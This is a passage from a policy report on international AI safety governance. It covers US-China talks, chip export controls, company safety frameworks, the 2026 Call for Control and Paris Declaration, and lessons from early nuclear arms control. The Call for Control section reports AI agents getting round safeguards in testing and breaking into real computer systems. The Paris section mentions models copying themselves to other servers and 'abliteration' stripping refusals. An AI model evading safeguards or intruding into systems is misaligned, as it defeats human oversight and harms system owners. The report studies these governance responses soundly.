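American policy on the talks has depended heavily on who is in office. The White House and the State Department ran the Geneva talks, but that arrangement ended when the administration that made it left office. The Treasury now leads the dialogue, while the Commerce Department decides on chip exports and houses CAISI, the American testing institute. The people who know most about testing models therefore work outside the department leading the dialogue. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have also differed over chip restrictions, although Bessent played this down after Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne.

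At least six Chinese state and party bodies sent people to Geneva, with the foreign ministry in charge. In September 2026 the commerce ministry reported on the first session of the new talks, and four days later the foreign ministry answered questions about the dialogue. Neither ministry said which of them would run it. China's testers also have no experience of the Network's joint exercises.

Placing AI within the trade talks helps because those talks have a regular schedule and the attention of both leaders, which the Geneva channel never had. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management might make the stability between the two countries more durable, as ABC News reported. But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt talks about AI accidents, and the current trade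 truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Chips

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep China from catching up in a technology with military uses. The restrictions have been in place throughout the talks. Before the Beijing summit in May, much of the speculation was about whether Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, would travel with Trump. According to Fudan University, Huang boarded the presidential plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. Some observers looked to this for a signal about export controls.

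The timing was more awkward in November, when the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on Monday the 16th, three days before Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Shenzhen. The rules now also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The most advanced chip China could still buy, with a licence, was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, and he thought it was probably many years behind.

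Bessent saw no conflict between the controls and the talks. In his view, competition has nothing to do with whether a human should approve a military operation, and America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. Events in 2026 partly support him, since the leaders met as planned despite the new rules. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were less confident that relations could withstand more such rules, and Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and export controls among the questions the two sides have yet to settle.

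American export controls on chips probably do little harm to modest cooperation, since the two countries can warn each other about accidents even while the United States denies China chips. The controls are a much greater obstacle to any limit on frontier AI. If a cap froze both countries at their current levels, it would preserve the American lead in computing power, and Chinese negotiators would have every reason to see it as another form of export control. Setting the same limit for both would require the United States to give up the advantage its chip policy is meant to protect.

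## Did governments and companies keep the promises of 2023 and 2024?

Governments kept their easier promises. They met again, linked their institutes and published a scientific report. They have not agreed on the shared risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually made the Seoul commitments published a safety framework, but four of the leading ones have since weakened their pledges to stop. The focus of the summits moved from safety to investment in 2025. After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, a different group of governments took up safety again, without the United States or China.

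The table lists the promises from Bletchley and Seoul that came closest to being checkable.

| Promise | Who made it | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet again | Bletchley signatories | 2024 | Kept: Seoul, May 2024 |
| Support a scientific report | Countries at Bletchley | No fixed date | Kept: two full editions by February 2026 |
| Develop a network of institutes | 10 countries and the EU | No date | Kept: November 2024 |
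| Develop proposals on shared risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | February 2025 | No shared thresholds by November 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework | 16 companies, later 20 | February 2025 | 12 of 20 |
| Stop if a model's risk stays above the company's threshold | The same companies | No date | Written out in full in six frameworks; four of those companies later weakened it |

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

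Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax later joined the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

By about March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models. The 12 exclude IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had none. So at most 12 companies met the deadline, including at most ten of the original 16 signatories. One of the 12 documents, from xAI, was a draft.

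The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that most of the original 16 companies had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, even though Meta and xAI are on METR's list, so it evidently did not consider publishing a document enough.

The latecomers had not caught up by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted 12 frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Five signatories from other countries had not either. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

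Mistral argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index's grading penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide which safety controls to build in. That may justify writing a different kind of framework, but it doesn't justify lacking a full one, since Mistral knew how it released its models when it signed in Seoul.

Seoul also doesn't deserve credit for all 12 frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the summit, and the commitments drew on those examples, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards, which is still a reasonable result for a promise with no penalty attached, especially as they include Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

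### What the frameworks lack

METR checked which elements the 12 frameworks contained in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full ability | 7 |

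The central promise made in Seoul was "not to develop or deploy" a model that stays above the company's thresholds. To repeat that promise in full, a company's framework needs thresholds, conditions for halting development and conditions for halting deployment. According to METR's table, only six of the 20 signatories have frameworks with all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI set thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development. Cohere's framework has none of the three.

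*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 documents for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

The frameworks are weakest in the parts an outsider would need to hold a company to its commitments. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

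Several companies measure the danger of a model against what competitors already offer. If one company's model gives some help to a person building a biological weapon, a second company can release a model that gives the same help and report that it has added no risk. If the first company then compares its next model with the second company's, both can gradually release more dangerous models while following their own frameworks.

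The low scores partly reflect a demanding scale. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the assessment and was lead author of the risk management framework behind its criteria. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades to develop their practices. And the assessment covers only what companies wrote down, so a company with a vague document may behave better than its score suggests. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

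### Weaker promises to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These four are among the six companies whose frameworks contained the whole Seoul rule in December 2025. The other two are G42 and Microsoft.

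The institute has campaigned for years for tougher action on AI, and Axios notes that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, which ran from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Their views matter less for the pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the companies' published documents.

It is less clear whether the changes break the Seoul commitments. The commitments allow revisions that a company publishes and explains, but the promise not to develop or deploy had no exception for a company whose rivals were going ahead. A company that adds such an exception may have followed the procedure for revisions while defeating most of the promise's purpose. Companies may not always have followed even that procedure, since Stelling and colleagues found earlier revisions that weakened commitments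 without a clear justification.

In the first half of 2026, some companies judged their own models too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public, but the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that an OpenAI model later faced similar restrictions. In these cases, the US government used its export-control powers to restrict models, a decision the Seoul commitments had left to companies.

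Law has also begun to replace the voluntary promise to publish a safety framework. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The Seoul summit probably contributed to this by helping to make frameworks normal, but by 2026 the pressure to improve them came from legislators.

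The Seoul ministers' plan for shared thresholds did not produce an agreed threshold, and neither law created one. The European code asks each company to define its own risk levels, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, according to excerpts quoted by METR. California's law also lets developers define their own thresholds.

### The Paris summit changes the subject

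France renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit and filled it with investment announcements. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and the European Commission followed with a €200 billion fund. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onward. Other organisations hurriedly arranged presentations of the company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new *International AI Safety Report* was presented in a back room.

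The official programme also left out any follow-up with the companies whose frameworks were due that week, according to Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. This was probably the most damaging omission, because the Seoul commitments could be enforced only through embarrassment. The summit was the one occasion when governments could have asked the late companies in public where their frameworks were.

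All three writers wanted a summit about safety and were clearly disappointed, but what happened to the final statement supports their criticism. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a leaked draft as vague, with no firm commitments and only a passing reference to the aims of Bletchley. *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations.

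*From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that China signed the Paris statement after staying out of the Seoul declaration. The United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries from the Bletchley process did not sign. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Many attributed the American refusal to the statement's language about diversity and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety, and he attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

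Britain rejected the text because it thought the text didn't address security sufficiently, while the American government objected to much of what safety rules would involve. Campos and Touzet saw the British refusal as a possible defence of the Bletchley legacy. Britain renamed its institute that same week, which fits its stated concern with national security but not a defence of the whole Bletchley agenda. Refusing also spared Britain a public disagreement with Washington, which may have influenced its decision.

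Governments kept the summit series going. India took over as host for February 2026, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In November 2026, France gathered governments and companies to discuss safety again. Their declaration listed earlier work it built on, including the Seoul company commitments and the G7's Hiroshima Process, but did not mention the New Delhi summit. This is weak evidence about what happened in New Delhi, because the list also leaves out Bletchley.

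### How the G7's language moved

The G7's texts show the same change of subject over a longer period. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, traces them from 2016. The early texts were mostly enthusiastic about AI, though in 2018 the leaders promised to encourage industry to address safety, security and potential misuse. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the Hiroshima code of conduct went much further and asked developers to test whether their models could copy themselves. The 2024 texts gave roughly equal attention to benefits and risks.

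In 2025, G7 leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that does not contain the word "safety". The main risks it covers are strain on power grids and some people or countries missing out on the technology. It does not mention AI-assisted biological weapons or fraud using faked videos.

Counting one word in one statement is a crude test, since the leaders could have discussed the same dangers under another name. But Kraus found similar changes elsewhere. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to limit the harm that AI could do to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and there was no effort at the 2025 conference to replace it. Technical cooperation continued in 2025, even though leaders mostly stopped talking about its purpose. Kraus's examples include the institutes' joint tests and the scientific report.

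Donald Trump's return to the White House explains only part of the change. France had started planning its Action Summit before the American election, and in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models.

### The Call for Control

The movement back towards safety began with smaller countries. On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland led a group of governments in publishing President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got round safeguards in testing and broken into real computer systems, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. They made three requests:

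- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

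Counts of the signatories vary. The Finnish list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two of the signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gives 22, which matches the number of names.

Eleven of the 20 countries on the Finnish list had not adopted the Seoul ministerial statement in their own names, judging by the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Five of the 11 belong to the EU, which had adopted it. The others are Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and South Africa. Concern about frontier AI had spread beyond the governments that started the summits. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22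 September, and that same week Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The Call goes further than any text from Bletchley or Seoul by suggesting an institution with real delegated authority, which would set standards and enable verification. However, the leaders asked UN members only to explore the idea. They addressed their first request, for mandatory testing, to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory, and they did not say they would pass a law requiring it.

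### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Ten companies and six countries initially signed the declaration, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, nine countries had signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with nine of the ten companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. In the Canadian version, signatories want urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification.

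The table sets the declaration beside the Seoul company commitments, the most precise of the earlier texts.

| Subject | Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Paris Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Companies assess their own models and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | A common framework to come; developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Stop if risk stays above the company's threshold | Build the means to shut a model down; no rule on when to use it |
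| Incidents | Work towards sharing information; encourage outsiders to report flaws | Rapid alerts and shared information on serious cyber and control incidents |
| Deadline | Frameworks by February 2025 | None |

The Paris signatories promised more cooperation on evaluation. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, anyone will be able to compare results from different testers, which the Network's early exercises showed to be surprisingly hard. But developers promised to support outside evaluation only where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that now gives outsiders little access could continue to do so.

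The shutdown promise is new. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model "within their control", including during training or internal use, and an auditor could check whether such a mechanism exists and works. If a model in training starts to copy itself to other servers, a company that has kept its Paris promise can stop it, but nothing in the declaration obliges the company to do so. Combined with the Seoul rule, the promise would make a decent rule, because the Seoul rule sets out when a company should stop, provided it has set a threshold for self-copying, but does not require a working shutdown mechanism.

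The shutdown promise does not apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the developer cannot control them. For these copies, the signatories only "acknowledge" the danger from people who remove a model's safeguards. One method they mention is "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

On incidents, the Seoul companies had agreed to work towards sharing information and to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities (text in AGORA). The Paris signatories described a more useful system, in which companies and governments would classify incidents in the same way and warn one another quickly. But their commitments get weaker as they get more specific. The signatories "are committed to" information sharing in general, only "recognize the value" of aligning their reports, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.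 They set no time limit, so even a delay as long as OpenAI's in the Australian case would not clearly break the declaration.

The declaration sounds more binding than the government texts from Seoul, because leaders and chief executives repeatedly "commit" to things, while the Seoul governments mostly affirmed and supported them. It still scores 0 for obligation on the scale used for the earlier texts, because it is a political declaration, and 0 for delegation, because oversight stays with national authorities. It scores 1 for precision, against 2 for the Seoul company commitments, because it has no deadline and no rule on when a company must stop. Its promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards applies only if national authorities have established or recognised such standards.

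### Who was missing

The United States did not sign in Paris, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Amazon and xAI are not on the published lists. Only five of the original 16 Seoul companies signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral. The group therefore lost several of the largest developers, and Mistral had still not published a full framework by the middle of that year. The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked force, which is fair because much of it depends on the signatories' own judgement.

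The Call and the Paris declaration together had the support of at least 24 countries, but only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. Germany, Australia and Singapore backed only the Call, while the United Kingdom, France and Japan backed only the declaration. The small overlap may be weak evidence of disagreement, since both texts remained open for signature and the Paris meeting was small.

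On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham put human control of advanced AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 usually works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the text or weaken it until it commits them to no more than the Bletchley Declaration did.

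## How does it compare with early cooperation on nuclear technology?

Governments reacted to the atomic bomb a little faster than they later reacted to frontier AI, and their goals were much more ambitious. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its bombs if an international authority took control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and the first lasting nuclear agency did not open until twelve years after the bombing.

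### From Hiroshima to the United Nations

On 15 November 1945, just over three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration in Washington. They accepted that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb and that no safeguards could reliably stop a country bent on aggression (Truman Library, 1945). They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but would not share industrial methods until "effective enforceable safeguards" existed, because much the same processes produce nuclear fuel and bombs. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission on control.

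The Soviet Union surprised the Americans by agreeing to the commission that December, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. It insisted only that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because the Soviet Union had a veto there. On 24 January 1946, the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems* (1946) shows 47 of the 51 members in favour and none against. Britain had submitted the draft on behalf of six governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, according to United Nations minutes.

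The United States and China also endorsed the same text at Bletchley, seven months after the alarm about AI. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima. They gave a standing body the job of making "specific proposals" for inspection and for eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, though the UN General Assembly allowed it only to make recommendations.

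A few insiders had started thinking about how to control the bomb before it became public. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union on controlling it. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that officials did little serious thinking about control until the bomb became public, so this head start probably explains little of the speed of early nuclear cooperation.

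### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written largely by consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspecting national nuclear plants would not be enough, and proposed that an international authority own all the uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would supply countries with fuel that the consultants hoped would be hard to turn into a bomb. It would spread its plants across many countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

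Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) explains why ownership by the authority would make inspection easier. If only the authority may run dangerous plants, an inspector who finds one run by anyone else has found a violation, whatever the plant is for. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock.

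Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, then discuss controls. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each side proposed the order of disarmament and inspection that suited it. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have lost their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet deposits while American factories went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only the secrecy of its research and uranium to bargain with, and that it was being asked to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead with the plan.

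Baruch concentrated on the veto, which critics such as Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, whatever the voting rules were.

The Soviet position shifted a little. In October a scientific adviser warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose any verification, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. But when the Commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of December, ten members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

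A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, though they admit knowing much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The November offer is the best evidence that a deal was possible, but the Wilson Center historian sees it as an attempt to make the Soviet alternative look coherent.

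### Three years side by side

The Commission kept meeting, with less and less hope. In 1948 the United States proposed suspending its work. A Soviet Ukrainian delegate told the UN Security Council that the proposal was meant to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, according to the online essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

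The table counts months from Hiroshima and from the open letter on AI of March 2023.

| Months after the alarm | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Declaration by three allies | Britain announces a summit |
| 6 | UN creates the Atomic Energy Commission | |
| 7 | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Bletchley Declaration |
| 10 | Baruch Plan and Soviet reply | |
| 14 | | Seoul summit; US-China talks in Geneva |
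| 17 | Vote on the Baruch Plan; Soviet Union abstains | |
| 20 | | Institutes found the Network |
| 33 | Commission asks to suspend its own work | Network drops "safety" from its name |

By December 2026, cooperation on AI was about 44 months old. Nuclear cooperation reached that age in April 1949, when talks were deadlocked and the first Soviet bomb test was four months away. The AI institutes were still working in December 2026, though on less ambitious tasks than the Commission had attempted.

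### What eventually worked

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. Its role was to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not divert that help to weapons. It did not own the world's uranium or nuclear plants. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, turn public attention away from weapons and shape the emerging world order.

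The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Moscow-Washington hotline, a teleprinter link, in June 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment each would supply, and each side wrote in its own language. The US-China incident channel of 2026 has a similar purpose, but neither government has published anything as specific about it.

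In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Each side could detect the banned kinds of test from outside the other's territory. The ban reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers each carried out more tests after it than before.

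The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while the other parties promised to accept inspections and never acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

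In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) cites one explanation for why this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The treaty therefore mostly restrained other countries. The superpowers had already built more than 10,000 warheads by 1959, and the treaty did not limit how many more they could build.

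### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the agency's checks that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They focus on fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. For a country without nuclear weapons, they work in four steps.

1. The country declares its nuclear material and where it is, and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear plants.
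2. Each plant keeps accounts, like a warehouse. The stock at the start of a period, plus what arrives, minus what leaves, should equal the stock at the end.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself by weighing it and taking samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it between visits.
4. If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, they report it through the agency's director general to its board, on which 35 governments sit. The board can find the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council.

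Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90. It should have 210 kilograms left, but inspectors find only 207. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that about 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so 3 missing kilograms are not an emergency, and they may be a measurement error. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, which could be enough for ten bombs, so the agency does not rely on accounts alone.

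The first step, declaration, is the weakest because a country can leave things out. Iraq accepted safeguards on its declared sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere, and inspectors discovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

The last step, enforcement, depends on politics. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council the next year. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the problem but could not force a solution, and the Council's permanent members still had the veto Baruch had wanted to remove.

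### The record on six measures

The table uses the same scale of 0 to 3 as the earlier ones. March 1970 is when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

| Measure | Nuclear, April 1949 | Nuclear, March 1970 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Standing UN body within 6 months | Lasting agency after 12 years | Declaration after 7 months, Network after 20 |
| Breadth | Both rivals in one commission | Both rivals in the agency and both treaties; France and China outside the treaties | Both rivals at Bletchley; China outside the Network |
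| Obligation | 0 | 2: binding, with an exit on notice | 0 for the summit texts and the Network |
| Precision | 1 | 3 for the test ban, 2 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 0 to 2 |
| Delegation | 0: could only recommend | 2: inspection and referral | 0 |
| Depth | 0: both countries kept building | 2: inspections and cleaner air, but growing arsenals | 1: new institutes, some of them already planned |

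Cooperation on AI is slightly ahead of where nuclear cooperation was at the same age, mainly because AI institutes do real work together. It is far behind the nuclear cooperation of 1970 on everything that makes an agreement binding. The first comparison seems fairer for judging whether governments were slow, but it makes AI look too good in one respect. The diplomats of 1946 tried and failed to give an international body control of the most dangerous nuclear work, and nobody has formally proposed doing the same for AI.

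### What carries over from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI. They conclude that a proposal that looks naive in normal times can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But support for such a proposal may be shallow. By mid-1946, the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. A president's call for an international AI agency would therefore be weak evidence that his government would submit to one.

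Another lesson is that inspections can reveal too much. An inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet nuclear programme. AI inspectors could cause a similar problem if they learned how a company trains its models, or gave a rival a chance to steal one. Better diplomacy would not remove this trade-off, but technical methods that reveal less might reduce it.

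Secrecy also misled American military planners, whom it was supposed to help. In a war plan of January 1946, they assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. AI companies have information that governments lack, so negotiators could easily bargain over capabilities they do not understand.

Zaidi and Dafoe are careful not to conclude too much from one episode. They also point to a difference that may make AI harder to limit. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a government has less reason to accept a cap.

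### Where the comparison misleads

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some look at the first years of the bomb, and others at international agencies, safety rules for power stations or strategy between rivals. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid policies that would fail and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

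That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it would apply to almost any comparison, since almost any could show something that won't work. Politicians and executives who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually go further and treat the agency as a model to copy. Three differences count against copying it.

Fissile material is scarce and inspectors can count it, so the theft of a kilogram of plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the plant's stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so this kind of accounting would not detect the theft. It could work better for the chips that train models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry of advanced chips, random audits and a rule that only countries under international inspection may import them. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making AI chips can be carried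 out by only one to three companies in the world, whereas each nuclear item under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. This concentration is a good reason to count chips, but counting them would not contain a trained model that has already leaked.

States owned the early nuclear programmes, so Truman could offer to give up American bombs. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. A government that wanted to put its country's frontier models under international control would first need legal power over the companies that built them.

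The third difference is that everyone had seen what the bomb could do. The AI incidents of 2026 were alarming, but none caused comparable destruction. Still, people can easily exaggerate how much Hiroshima helped cooperation. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that several people involved in the early nuclear age thought they could not stop it. The bombing led governments to start talks within months, but an arms race still followed.

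### The line between peaceful and dangerous use

Klyman and Piliero give a further reason to doubt the comparison, arguing that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use that AI lacks. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from used fuel, but the same AI model that helps a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

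Röhrlich replies that governments had to negotiate the line between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been arguments about where it lies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) draws much the same conclusion from the declaration of November 1945, arguing that any barrier between the two uses had to rest on "political bargains".

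The early plans support Röhrlich. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants put much of their hope in "denatured" fuel, which could power a reactor but not be used in a bomb. Other scientists soon objected that this was impractical, and they turned out to be right. Baruch told the Commission that the line between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast" and that the authority would have to keep revising it. Klyman and Piliero's examples are also less clear than they suggest. France separates plutonium to make fuel for power stations, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can enrich it further for a bomb.

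The lack of an obvious limit does not rule out an agreement on AI, because negotiators could set one and change it later. But their job would be harder than that of nuclear negotiators. Once governments had agreed on a limit for enriched uranium, a laboratory could measure whether a sample was above it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing power used to train a model, which Belfield describes as only a proxy for what the model can do.

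## How does it compare with biological and chemical weapons?

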